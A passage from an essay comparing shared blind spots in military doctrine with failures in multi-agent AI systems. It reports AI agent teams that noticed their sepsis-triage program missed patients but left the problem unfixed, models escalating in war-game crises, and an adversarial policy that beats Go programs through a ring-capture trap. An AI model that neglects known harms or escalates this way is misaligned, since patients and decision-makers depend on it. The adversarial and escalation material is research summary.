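Neither experiment let the agents discuss their reasons, although discussion is the usual argument for using a panel. *MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined six published systems in which agents confer about medical questions, often in the role of different specialists. The study ran 3,600 cases, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for the agents that answered written questions and Qwen3-VL for those that examined images. Two annotators then read the records and classified what had gone wrong.

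In the most common failure, at 19.7 per cent, a gap in the base model led all the agents to accept the same false premise, and discussion then only confirmed it. In another 5.9 per cent, a majority overrode a correct minority. Successful cases also showed little sign of useful debate, since every agent had been right from the start in 68.6 per cent of them.

Gu and colleagues also had an AI auditor trace how opinions shifted. By its count, a correct minority gave in to a wrong majority in 24 to 38 per cent of cases, depending on the system, and won the majority over in 2.3 per cent at most. The first figure is probably far too high, because it closely follows the systems' overall error rates. One system, ColaCare, answered only 17 per cent of the hardest set of questions correctly, and the auditor attributed 82 per cent of its cases there to a suppressed minority. That would mean some agent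 knew the answer nearly every time the group got it wrong, which is hard to believe. The annotators' 5.9 per cent is a safer estimate. The finding that a correct minority rarely persuades the majority is more believable, and also more worrying for anyone who relies on a dissenter to correct the group's mistakes.

Giving agents different roles did not reliably make them think differently. In 8.4 per cent of the failures, agents cast as different specialists produced the same generic advice. When Begin and colleagues told their ten traders to act as a sceptic, a domain expert and so on, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, but the market did not become clearly more accurate. Gu and colleagues did not test panels of mixed models on the same written questions, so their results don't show how many of the false agreements a second model would have prevented.

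### An out-of-date report

Agents can share a source of information as well as a model, much as Israel's generals in 1973 depended on one intelligence branch. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. The larger server was down for the first two rounds and could then process six jobs a round. The smaller one could process two a round throughout. All the agents read the same status report, which ran two rounds late and so still showed the larger server as down after the server had recovered.

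In one version of the experiment, 12 agents still had unfinished jobs when the larger server came back. Ezaki and colleagues recorded 1,152 choices that copies of two models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, made at this point. No agent tried the recovered server, even when the instructions included a reminder about the report's timestamps.

Ezaki and colleagues then added 69 words explaining that the server might recover. The explanation had almost no effect when the report was brief. When the report also gave each server's reading its own time and labelled it as delayed, 58 per cent of the Luna agents and 99 per cent of the Haiku agents tried the larger server. The agents needed to know that a change was possible and to see that their information predated it.

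It would be unfair to call their earlier behaviour dogmatic, because nobody had told them that a dead server could come back and they had no contrary evidence to explain away. They were more like officers who have never considered an attack through a forest than officers who have read a warning about one and dismissed it.

In another version, good news caused a different problem. Nine agents with jobs left learned that the larger server had just completed a job. The two servers together could have finished eight of the nine jobs. In all 24 trials with Haiku, every agent chose the larger server, so it finished six jobs and the smaller one stood idle. Any single agent that switched to the idle server would have been certain to finish its job, while its chance at the crowded server was two in three.

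Part of the cause was that the agents all had the same information. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without any instruction on how to use it. With two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members had different numbers spread over both servers and finished more jobs than groups whose members shared one number. Copies of one model can therefore act differently if their inputs differ. Officers from one staff college usually have that advantage already, because they are in different places and hear different reports.

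### Failures that a shared blind spot cannot explain

Two other experiments kept the model the same and changed only how the work was organised. If a model succeeds alone but several copies of it fail when working together, a lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several people with a team in which each person had their own agent. The people wanted different things from a shared resource. In one setting, researchers' agents competed for an overnight computing budget. In another, programmers' agents had to get corrections into a shared program before a deadline. In a third, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, with the medical details arriving over several calls. The table shows the results for two Claude models when the agents could message one another.

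| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Shared program: value of corrections merged, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

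In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and a single agent met a particular person's request about twice as often as a team did. OpenAI's models also did worse in teams.

The causes were mostly ordinary organisational problems. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group bookings, somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in view only 47 to 67 per cent of the time when it committed. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings, this time blocking the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73 per cent of them, compared with 46 per cent when they were rerun without the block.

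More communication was not always better. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without messaging (81 per cent) than with it (70 per cent). The patient notes they all shared probably helped the teams that could not message.

This result favours central control, but the single agent received every request itself, in one place, an advantage few headquarters have. General Lafontaine, for example, worked under central control at Sedan and spent much of the night looking for his superior. The experiment also compared agents pursuing separate interests with one agent that could weigh them all, so it is better evidence about rivalry and divided information than about whether several similar advisers do better than one.

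In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. They found that the teams achieved more of their business goals but kept less closely to the rules of behaviour their models had learned. They suspected that agents given a small part of a job overlooked the ethical limits on the whole job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built on this work in *Aligning AI Teams*, which studied agents with a common goal.

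Srinivasan and colleagues tested this by having AI agents write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said the program must catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the required 27 at $4,000 each while discharging the rest at $500 each would cost $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and money. In some runs one agent wrote the whole program, and in others a manager divided the job among eight programmers, all copies of the same model.

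With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 points for Opus 4.1, and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace most of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they less often discovered that it missed patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to treat it as outside their part of the job. The average gap across the models was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 after Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

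That analysis alone could mislead, because the AI model that labelled the agents' behaviour had been given each program's results. It had to quote evidence from the records, but the results may still have biased its labels. An intervention gives firmer support. When the manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code, results usually improved a good deal, with no change to the agents' underlying model.

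On a second task, which involved a program for recommending news articles, teams let through more misinformation than single agents did, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. The gap was 12 to 17 points for four of the models and only 3 for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was the only model for which testing, noticing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap. The study tested only Claude models, and other companies' models may divide responsibility differently.

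The right fix depends on why the group failed. If each agent detected the problem but left it to another agent, mixing models may not help, because a mixed team can divide its duties just as badly. Giving one agent more authority won't help if no copy could detect the problem. A simple way to tell which happened is to run a single copy on the whole task.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

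War games allow a more direct comparison with people. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave national-security experts and three OpenAI models the same fictional crisis, with an American carrier group facing a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, players advised the president on rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, after the weapon misfired and killed militia members, they planned a response to China. The game offered 21 possible actions over the two moves.

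The full version of the paper covers 214 experts in 48 teams. Many were not officers, since the experts came from universities, government and intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. Lamparth and colleagues report 107 experts in the abstract of the conference version, perhaps from an earlier stage of the same sample.

On average, the models' choices were fairly similar to the experts'. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched them on only 10 and 9, respectively. The spread of choices is more informative than the averages. The table shows how often teams took aggressive actions in the second move, depending on how they had begun.

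| Players | Aggressive after an aggressive first move | Aggressive after a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

About a third of the expert teams that first tried to calm the crisis also avoided aggressive actions in the second move, compared with about one in seven of GPT-4o's simulated teams. The share of expert teams that did act aggressively, 65 per cent, could be off by about 15 points either way, so the difference from GPT-4 may be due to chance. The differences from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are more convincing.

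The players in the simulated teams made short statements and mostly agreed with each other, in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony", even when the instructions stressed that they had to discuss the decision. Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team chose. An army that asked one of these models to play different generals, hoping for a range of views, would have got much the same view each time.

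These models are now several generations old, and Lamparth and colleagues had one model write all the players' lines. Separate agents might argue more. But *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026), which compares models with security professionals, describes a similar narrowing in survey answers. The professionals often contradicted one another, depending on their experience and where they worked. The models tended towards moderate, general answers even when given distinct expert roles. Their answers also stayed much the same for different survey years, while the professionals' views changed.

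Models from different companies do not all behave alike in a crisis. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, put six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, through four political simulations that American students had already played. In the first round, the models' choices matched the students' between 25 per cent (Grok) and 54 per cent (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, after events had moved on, the range was 16 to 33 per cent. The models also agreed less with one another in the second round, so any habits they shared at the start did not keep their choices aligned for long.

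All six models chose more severe actions in the second round. Gemini and Claude escalated the most and ChatGPT stayed fairly steady, while Grok and Qwen varied widely between scenarios. The students also escalated and were in the middle of the range, with about as much spread as before. So the models' choices, taken together, were not obviously less varied than the students'.

Solopova and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the models share some habits of reasoning, because they agreed slightly more with one another than with the students. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the six models scored 0.41, and adding the students' choices lowered this to 0.39. The difference is tiny, and the comparison can't show how much student groups would have disagreed with one another over the same decision, because each country or organisation in a simulation had only one group.

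Models that behave differently can still avoid the same options. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set three leading models against one another in simulated nuclear crises. They differed in how and when they escalated, but none ever chose any of the conciliatory steps on the list of options. This looks like a shared gap, but without human players in the same game, nobody can tell whether the models or the scenarios caused it.

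Small changes to the question can matter as much as the choice of model. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which rewording a crisis, or running it again, changed what models decided. In one of them, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A staff that tried several wordings would therefore get more varied answers, but not necessarily better ones. Repetition also cannot expose a bias that every run shares. A commentary in War on the Rocks compares such repetition to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

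The human half of these experiments is the weaker one for studying doctrine. Lamparth and colleagues' experts came from many professions and several countries, and Solopova and colleagues' players were students. Both studies therefore compare language models with a mixed group of people, who should disagree more than officers of one army would. To measure the effect of a common doctrine, researchers would have to give the same crisis to officers from several staff colleges and check whether officers from the same college made more similar choices than officers from different ones.

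## Observation of AI systems in use, and what adversaries can exploit

In laboratory studies, copies of one model often fail together. Companies, by contrast, run their agents with different tools and data, and their staff may catch mistakes. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded that agents built on the same base model, or using the same tools, may fail together. They found little evidence of this in deployed systems so far, but said the risk may grow as systems of several agents become more common.

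The main reason to expect such failures is that there are few suppliers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that few companies can afford to build the most capable models. Many agents will therefore probably run on a small number of similar models and inherit the same faults, security weaknesses and biases.

Agents have spread further since the safety report came out in February 2026. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes agents that process documents, answer customers and write software, and that are beginning to deal with other organisations' agents. There still seems to be no well-documented incident in which agents at several organisations misjudged the same situation because they shared a model. This is only weak reassurance, because each organisation normally sees only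 its own agents' mistakes.

### Items that every commercial service got wrong

Finding shared mistakes requires testing several companies' products on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses records from an audit of services sold by companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon between 2020 and 2022. The services performed one of three tasks: recognising facial expressions, recognising spoken commands, or judging whether a text was positive or negative. The audit compared three services for each task, using eleven datasets in all.

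All three services were wrong on the same 0.2 to 18.1 per cent of items, depending on the dataset. For four of the datasets, the table compares this rate with the rate expected if the services' errors were independent.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions (ExpW) | 27%, 35%, 38% | 3.6% | 18.1% |
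| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Takeaway reviews (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 4%, 11%, 49% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Improvements to individual services did little to help with the items that all three got wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service reduced its error rate on the takeaway reviews by 2.5 percentage points. It corrected 78 reviews that the other two services also got wrong, but it began to fail on 78 others that they got wrong, so the number that all three got wrong stayed the same. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues examined, items that both other services had failed made up 27 per cent of those a service could have corrected, but only 10 per cent of the gain came from them.

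Difficulty explains part of this pattern. Ten people had labelled each picture in one set of faces, and the services were more likely to fail together on pictures that people disagreed about. But they also failed together on some pictures that nearly everyone labelled the same way. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone could explain the results only if about a quarter of the items were roughly three and a half times as error-prone as average. They suspected that common training data or components also played a part, but could not test this because the companies disclosed too little about how they built the services.

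They also compared two medical models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, using biopsies as the correct answers. The dermatologists' results were more alike than the models', but only the models showed a difference by skin colour. On the darkest skin, the two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. Two doctors and two models are too few to tell us much about either group in general, but the comparison is a reminder that replacing a model with a person does not guarantee an independent opinion.

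The study is now mainly of historical interest because these services predate the chatbots and agents that most companies use today. It also tested the services on standard datasets, so it shows that products on the market shared errors, but not how many customers got wrong results from all of them.

### Do the models' errors spread to people?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* covers later models and also examines whether their mistakes have spread to human forecasters. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three different companies, gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The paper defines a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. Leaving out the 154 questions whose answers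 were probably in the models' training data hardly changed the average correlation.

These figures are less alarming than they look, because every forecaster's error on a question contains the same outcome. Suppose two people independently answer each question with a random number between 0 and 100 per cent, and half of the events happen. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.75, even though their forecasts are unrelated. The correlations therefore cannot show by themselves that the models reason alike. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This may be a sign of shared reasoning, but any forecaster who stayed close to 50 per cent would also overestimate if most of the events did not happen.

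To see whether people had picked up the models' errors, the study used 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It compared the Metaculus crowd's forecasts just before that November with its forecasts the following February. The crowd had moved slightly towards the forecasts that the models later gave. But it had also moved towards the actual outcomes, as forecasters should when news comes in, and any reasonably accurate model's forecasts would also be close to those outcomes. After allowing for this, the crowd moved only about 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points of difference between them. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them, so the effect could easily be zero.

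This result does not show that people are unaffected by the models' errors. A study of this size had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the site combines their forecasts using a kind of median, which a few people copying a chatbot would hardly shift. In addition, the three models came out well after February 2023, so the test could detect only errors they shared with the first version of ChatGPT. A better test would give some people a model's forecast, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups' errors.

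The last part of the study compares the subjects on which people and models were too confident that something would happen. Before ChatGPT's launch, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. On technology, both people and models were about 25 points too high. After the launch, the correlation fell to −0.28, though it would be expected to rise if people were absorbing the models' errors. The study suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training text.

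This explanation is plausible, but five subject areas are too few to support it, and the change was not statistically significant. The shared outcomes may also explain the change. The study appears to use a single set of model errors for both periods, and about three quarters of the questions behind that set date from before the launch. If so, people's earlier errors would resemble the models' errors partly because they concerned the same events, and this would be less true of their later errors.

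### One trap for several Go programs

An adversary can look for a shared mistake rather than wait for one to turn up by chance. The clearest example comes from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches through possible continuations.

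In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. This took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker then won 97 per cent of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be much stronger than the best human players. The attacker was poor at Go and lost to human amateurs.

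The attacker won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before it lost the ring. More searching helped, but when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of the time.

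Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but surprisingly high for a player that amateurs can beat. The attacker had learned to predict KataGo's moves and kept predicting the same moves for its new opponents. People could adapt the trap better. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the games and then used the trap without a computer's help, beating a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go website more than 90 per cent of the time. The expert also beat Leela Zero, and other players have used the trap against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

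So the programs had the same weakness, but an attacker had to adjust to each one to exploit it reliably. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that people can easily teach novices to defend against the trap. The weakness was therefore not simply a problem too hard for everyone, which is the usual alternative explanation for shared errors.

KataGo's developer began training it against the trap in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions where the ring was already forming. This worked against the original attacker, which lost all 50 games in one test against a May 2023 version of KataGo. But researchers kept retraining the attacker, as the table shows.

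| KataGo version | Positions examined per move | Wins for an attacker retrained against the defences |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% (original attacker) |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the attackers had different amounts of training, but they show that the defence made the trap less reliable without removing it. Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. The final defender beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. However, a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions, that attacker won only 4 per cent. The defence had therefore made attacks harder, although another attacker, with more training,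 still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 positions.

Tseng and colleagues then tested whether the programs' common network design was the cause. They trained a new program with a different design, a vision transformer, entirely on games it played against itself. A retrained version of the attacker beat it 78 per cent of the time, and even the original attacker won 2.5 per cent of games when the new program searched less. This rules out the old design as the cause and shows that two systems can have the same blind spot without learning from the same games. The researchers think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that meets only copies of itself may never face an opponent who plays this way. An army whose exercises assume its own doctrine has much the same problem. The researchers could not confirm that self-play was the cause, because they did not train a comparable program without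 it.

It is unclear how vulnerable the programs are today, because the detailed tests end with the May 2024 version. In August 2026 Ke Jie, a former world number one, said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be hopeless players, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. That sounds like the same trap, but 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user's post on a Chinese news site, does not identify the weakness or the program version.

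A more famous human victory that summer had little to do with exploiting a weakness in the AI. The South Korean journalist 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo by two games to one. But the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), reported that Shin started with a two-stone advantage and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. It described Shin protecting his early lead in the second game with careful, conventional play.

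With language models, too, an attack found on one model often works on others. In both cases an attacker can practise on a copy first, which German officers planning against France in 1940 could not do.

### A shared component is not a shared frame

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that guards Windows computers against attack. The software tried to read data that was not there. Because it runs deep inside the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

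People often cite this outage as a warning about monoculture, and it does show how much damage one widely used product can do. But the fault involved no misjudgment and was unrelated to the computers' work, so a machine that printed boarding passes crashed in the same way as one that held patients' records. A shared frame, by contrast, causes errors of judgment, and only in particular situations. The system keeps running and gives a plausible but wrong answer, so nobody may notice for months.

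General Lafontaine had both kinds of trouble at Sedan. The cut telephone cables were a shared component, and the belief that an attack needed permission was part of a shared frame. New cables would have solved only the first problem. Similarly, if an AI company's servers fail and every agent that depends on them stops, restarting the servers won't change how any agent interprets a situation. The safety report's warning covers both kinds of failure, since it mentions common tools as well as common base models.

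Showing a shared frame in deployed systems would require different evidence. Suppose five insurers check claims with agents built on one base model, and all five agents, while working normally, approve the same kind of forged invoice. Experienced assessors reject the same invoices, so the forgeries are detectable. Investigators then rerun the claims with another base model, keeping the instructions, tools and databases the same, and the agents no longer approve most of them. This would be strong evidence that the original base model caused the shared error, especially if the investigators had decided beforehand how much agreement to expect from unrelated models. If the forger had also practised on one insurer before approaching the other four, that would show that an adversary had exploited the similarity.

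The Go programs come closest to this standard. They were working normally, novices could learn to see the danger, and a person who had studied one program's defeats went on to beat others, including one on a public website. However, the programs had no common base model, and nothing beyond a game was at stake. Toups and colleagues studied commercial services, but nobody could replace the services' components to find the cause.

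If the insurance case happened, it might go unrecognised. Each insurer would find a few bad payments in its own accounts and blame its own agent. Toups and colleagues point out that companies often cannot see one another's decisions, and that no single company is responsible for the failures they share. To spot the pattern, someone with access to all five insurers' claims, such as a regulator, would have to compare them.

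## Trials of remedies: dissent, revision and mixed models

An army or company that suspects its members share a blind spot can appoint someone to argue against them, rewrite what it teaches them, or bring in people or machines that work differently. Organisations have tried all three, but seldom in a way that shows what would have happened otherwise.

### Israel's devil's advocates

After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up an office to argue against its own analysts. Israelis call it Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". The Jerusalem Post counts the office among the main results of the Agranat Commission's report.

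*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes the devil's advocate office in Israeli military intelligence, which was staffed by experienced officers whom the analysts respected. They wrote papers against the analysts' assessments and sent them directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. They also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo against their own department, and by Kuperwasser's account senior officers did not criticise those who did. Analysts seldom wrote these memos, and Kuperwasser suggests that the official assessments may already have included their views. But Kuperwasser had run the research division until 2006, and junior analysts who thought dissent was risky may not have told him.

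The office has sometimes been right when it mattered. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, a missile hit an Israeli naval vessel and killed four people. The ship's anti-missile system was off because naval intelligence had denied that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, had such missiles. The devil's advocate had argued from intelligence reports that it did. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devils advocacy and cyber security* presents this as a case in which the office had an impact, although its warning did not get the system turned on.

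In September 2023 the head of the office warned four times that Hamas might soon start a conflict, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. The officer sent papers to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and repeated the warning at an annual assessment meeting on the 26th and in front of the head of military intelligence on the 27th. The officer argued that Hamas had reason to act because the Palestinian Authority was recovering and Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia.

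This account comes from a letter the officer wrote two months after the attack, which an Israeli television channel reported. The officer is unlikely to have invented the papers, because they were dated and had many readers. But the letter describes a warning of a confrontation, not of a mass assault across the border, so a minister could have believed the warning and still expected only rockets.

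Two correct warnings are not enough to judge the office, because anyone who regularly argues against the accepted view will sometimes be right by chance. Judging it would require all its papers since the 1970s, including the warnings of things that never happened. The office also has a duty to disagree. If it objects whether or not an assessment is sound, readers learn nothing from the objection itself and have to judge its arguments using the same assumptions that the office exists to challenge.

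The office also depends on the people it criticises. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a 2023 Hebrew book based partly on internal documents, reports that the office was most effective when the head of military intelligence trusted the person running it. Unsettling the analysts strained the office's relations with them and could lead to its exclusion from their discussions. Similar efforts in the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and the Shin Bet were less successful. The book judges the office by whether it makes analysts compete and sharpen their arguments, rather than whether its own assessments prove right. That may be a fair way to judge a critic, but the office could have met that standard in September 2023, the month before the Hamas attack.

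### Assigned and genuine dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether a devil's advocate has the same effect on people's thinking as a real opponent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the first experiment, which began in 1998. Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. The experimenters had scripted all the messages. Every participant favoured less than $150,000 and saw that two others agreed. In some groups the remaining member agreed too. In others that member argued for a high award, either from conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the arguments were identical in both cases.

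Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in support of the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants did not know what the first advocate really thought, knew that the second disagreed with the assigned position, and knew that the third believed it. Each group discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and the participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Only the real dissenter led them to list more solutions and more creative ones. The advocate who believed the position did no better than the other advocates, although this advocate differed from the real dissenter only in having been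 asked by the experimenter to play the role.

The head of the Israeli office was in much the same position in September 2023. The officer seems to have believed the warning, but everyone who received it knew that the officer's job was to give such warnings. If Nemeth's result carries over, that knowledge alone would have weakened the warning. It may not carry over, because the participants read scripted messages on a screen, while an intelligence office can choose its own arguments and bring new evidence. Neither experiment measured whether people reached the right decision.

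Experiments with real discussions had similar results. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Groups whose members disagreed from the start were less prone to look only for information that supported their preferred option. Using a devil's advocate helped less. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave groups a problem with a correct answer that members could find only by combining what each of them knew. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong answer hardly ever solved it, while those that began divided did significantly better, even when every member's first choice was wrong. The divided groups did better mainly because they discussed the problem more intensively.

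So a dissenter can help without being right, but someone in the group must have the missing information. When copies of one AI model all lack it, a debate among them cannot supply it. That may be why giving copies different roles helped the prediction market and the medical panels so little.

The CIA failed to predict the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, and its director, William Colby, wanted an automatic challenge to the consensus. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) describes a 1974 study of the idea. Some officials interviewed for the study objected that devil's advocates drift towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows they are playing a role. One asked what policymakers could do with an opposing case that the analysts had no grounds to accept. The study found that managers were most willing to accept the versions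 of devil's advocacy least likely to have any real effect. A compromise in February 1975 would have provided an advocate only for especially important or controversial papers, but Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it.

### Rewriting the doctrine

An organisation can also change what it teaches, as the French Army did in the middle of its defeat. General Weygand replaced Gamelin on 19 May 1940, nine days after the German invasion began. He had too few troops for a solid front along the rivers Somme and Aisne, because the Germans had cut off many of the best divisions in the north. In the last week of May he ordered the army to turn villages and woods into strongpoints, placed one behind another, that could fire in every direction. The men in them were to keep fighting after German tanks had gone past, and gunners were to aim field guns directly at the tanks.

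French infantry had defended in depth in 1918, but Weygand's order also accepted gaps in the front, which the methodical battle was meant to prevent. When the Germans attacked on 5 June, French troops in strongpoints near Amiens and Péronne held up the panzer divisions there for about two days and destroyed many tanks. But the French had few reserves to counter-attack between the strongpoints. Other German divisions broke through nearer the coast, and on 14 June the Germans entered Paris.

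The French Army changed its method within two weeks of losing the river bank at Sedan, which is evidence that its officers could learn. The new method does not fully explain the stiffer resistance in June, because by then the French also knew roughly where the attack would come and had seen how German tanks fought.

In a 1973 lecture, Michael Howard explained why he valued this kind of speed above having the right doctrine in peacetime. He compared peacetime soldiers to sailors who must estimate their position in fog, with the last war as the land they left behind. Their likely error grows as the peace goes on. A small war elsewhere may give them a glimpse of where they are, but they can easily misread it. The enemy is in the same fog, so the side that corrects its mistakes sooner has the advantage.

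Howard's reasoning about peacetime error is persuasive, but June 1940 shows that even a quick correction can come too late. The British and Indian forces in Burma could take much longer to correct themselves because they had a thousand miles in which to retreat. An army that expects its doctrine to be wrong needs enough space or reserves to survive until it learns what is wrong with it.

The US Army had more time, because it revised its doctrine in peace. After Vietnam, its manual was outdated and the Soviet army had modernised. General William DePuy, the head of the US Army's training and doctrine command, oversaw a new manual in 1976. It told commanders to move forces sideways to meet the main Soviet attack, keep few reserves and rely on modern firepower to win the first battle. Critics such as William Lind, a Senate aide, argued that this was too defensive, and the army's own journal,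 *Military Review*, published the dispute. General Donn Starry had helped to write the manual, but while commanding a corps in Germany he came to doubt that it could deal with the Soviet forces behind the first wave. He succeeded DePuy in 1977. The 1982 manual, prepared under his direction, told the army to seize the initiative and strike these later waves far behind the front, an approach called AirLand Battle.

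*Lessons from the Past*, an essay from the Association of the United States Army, judges that the army's manuals of 1976 and 1982 both fell short and that only the 1986 edition, published 13 years after the reforms began, was "right enough". The army wrote all three for a war with the Soviet Union that it never fought. Its study of the 1991 Gulf War found that the fighting had closely matched the 1986 manual. The essay considers this praise too generous because the world had already changed. The manual assumed that an allied government would look after the population, so it was little help after the army had overthrown a government.

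Open criticism did not always lead to correction, either. In 1996 the American naval officer Gerard Roncolato warned, in *Methodical Battle Didn't Work Then . . . Won't Work Now*, that American forces were learning from the Gulf War to rely on the kind of central control that had failed the French. Iraq had let its enemies assemble for six months, and a better opponent would not. AUSA recalls that serving army officers also criticised the military fashions of the 1990s in print, but that the army as an institution did not challenge those fashions. The critics of 1976 had an advantage, because the general in charge of the next manual had come to share some of their doubts.

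### When revision goes too far

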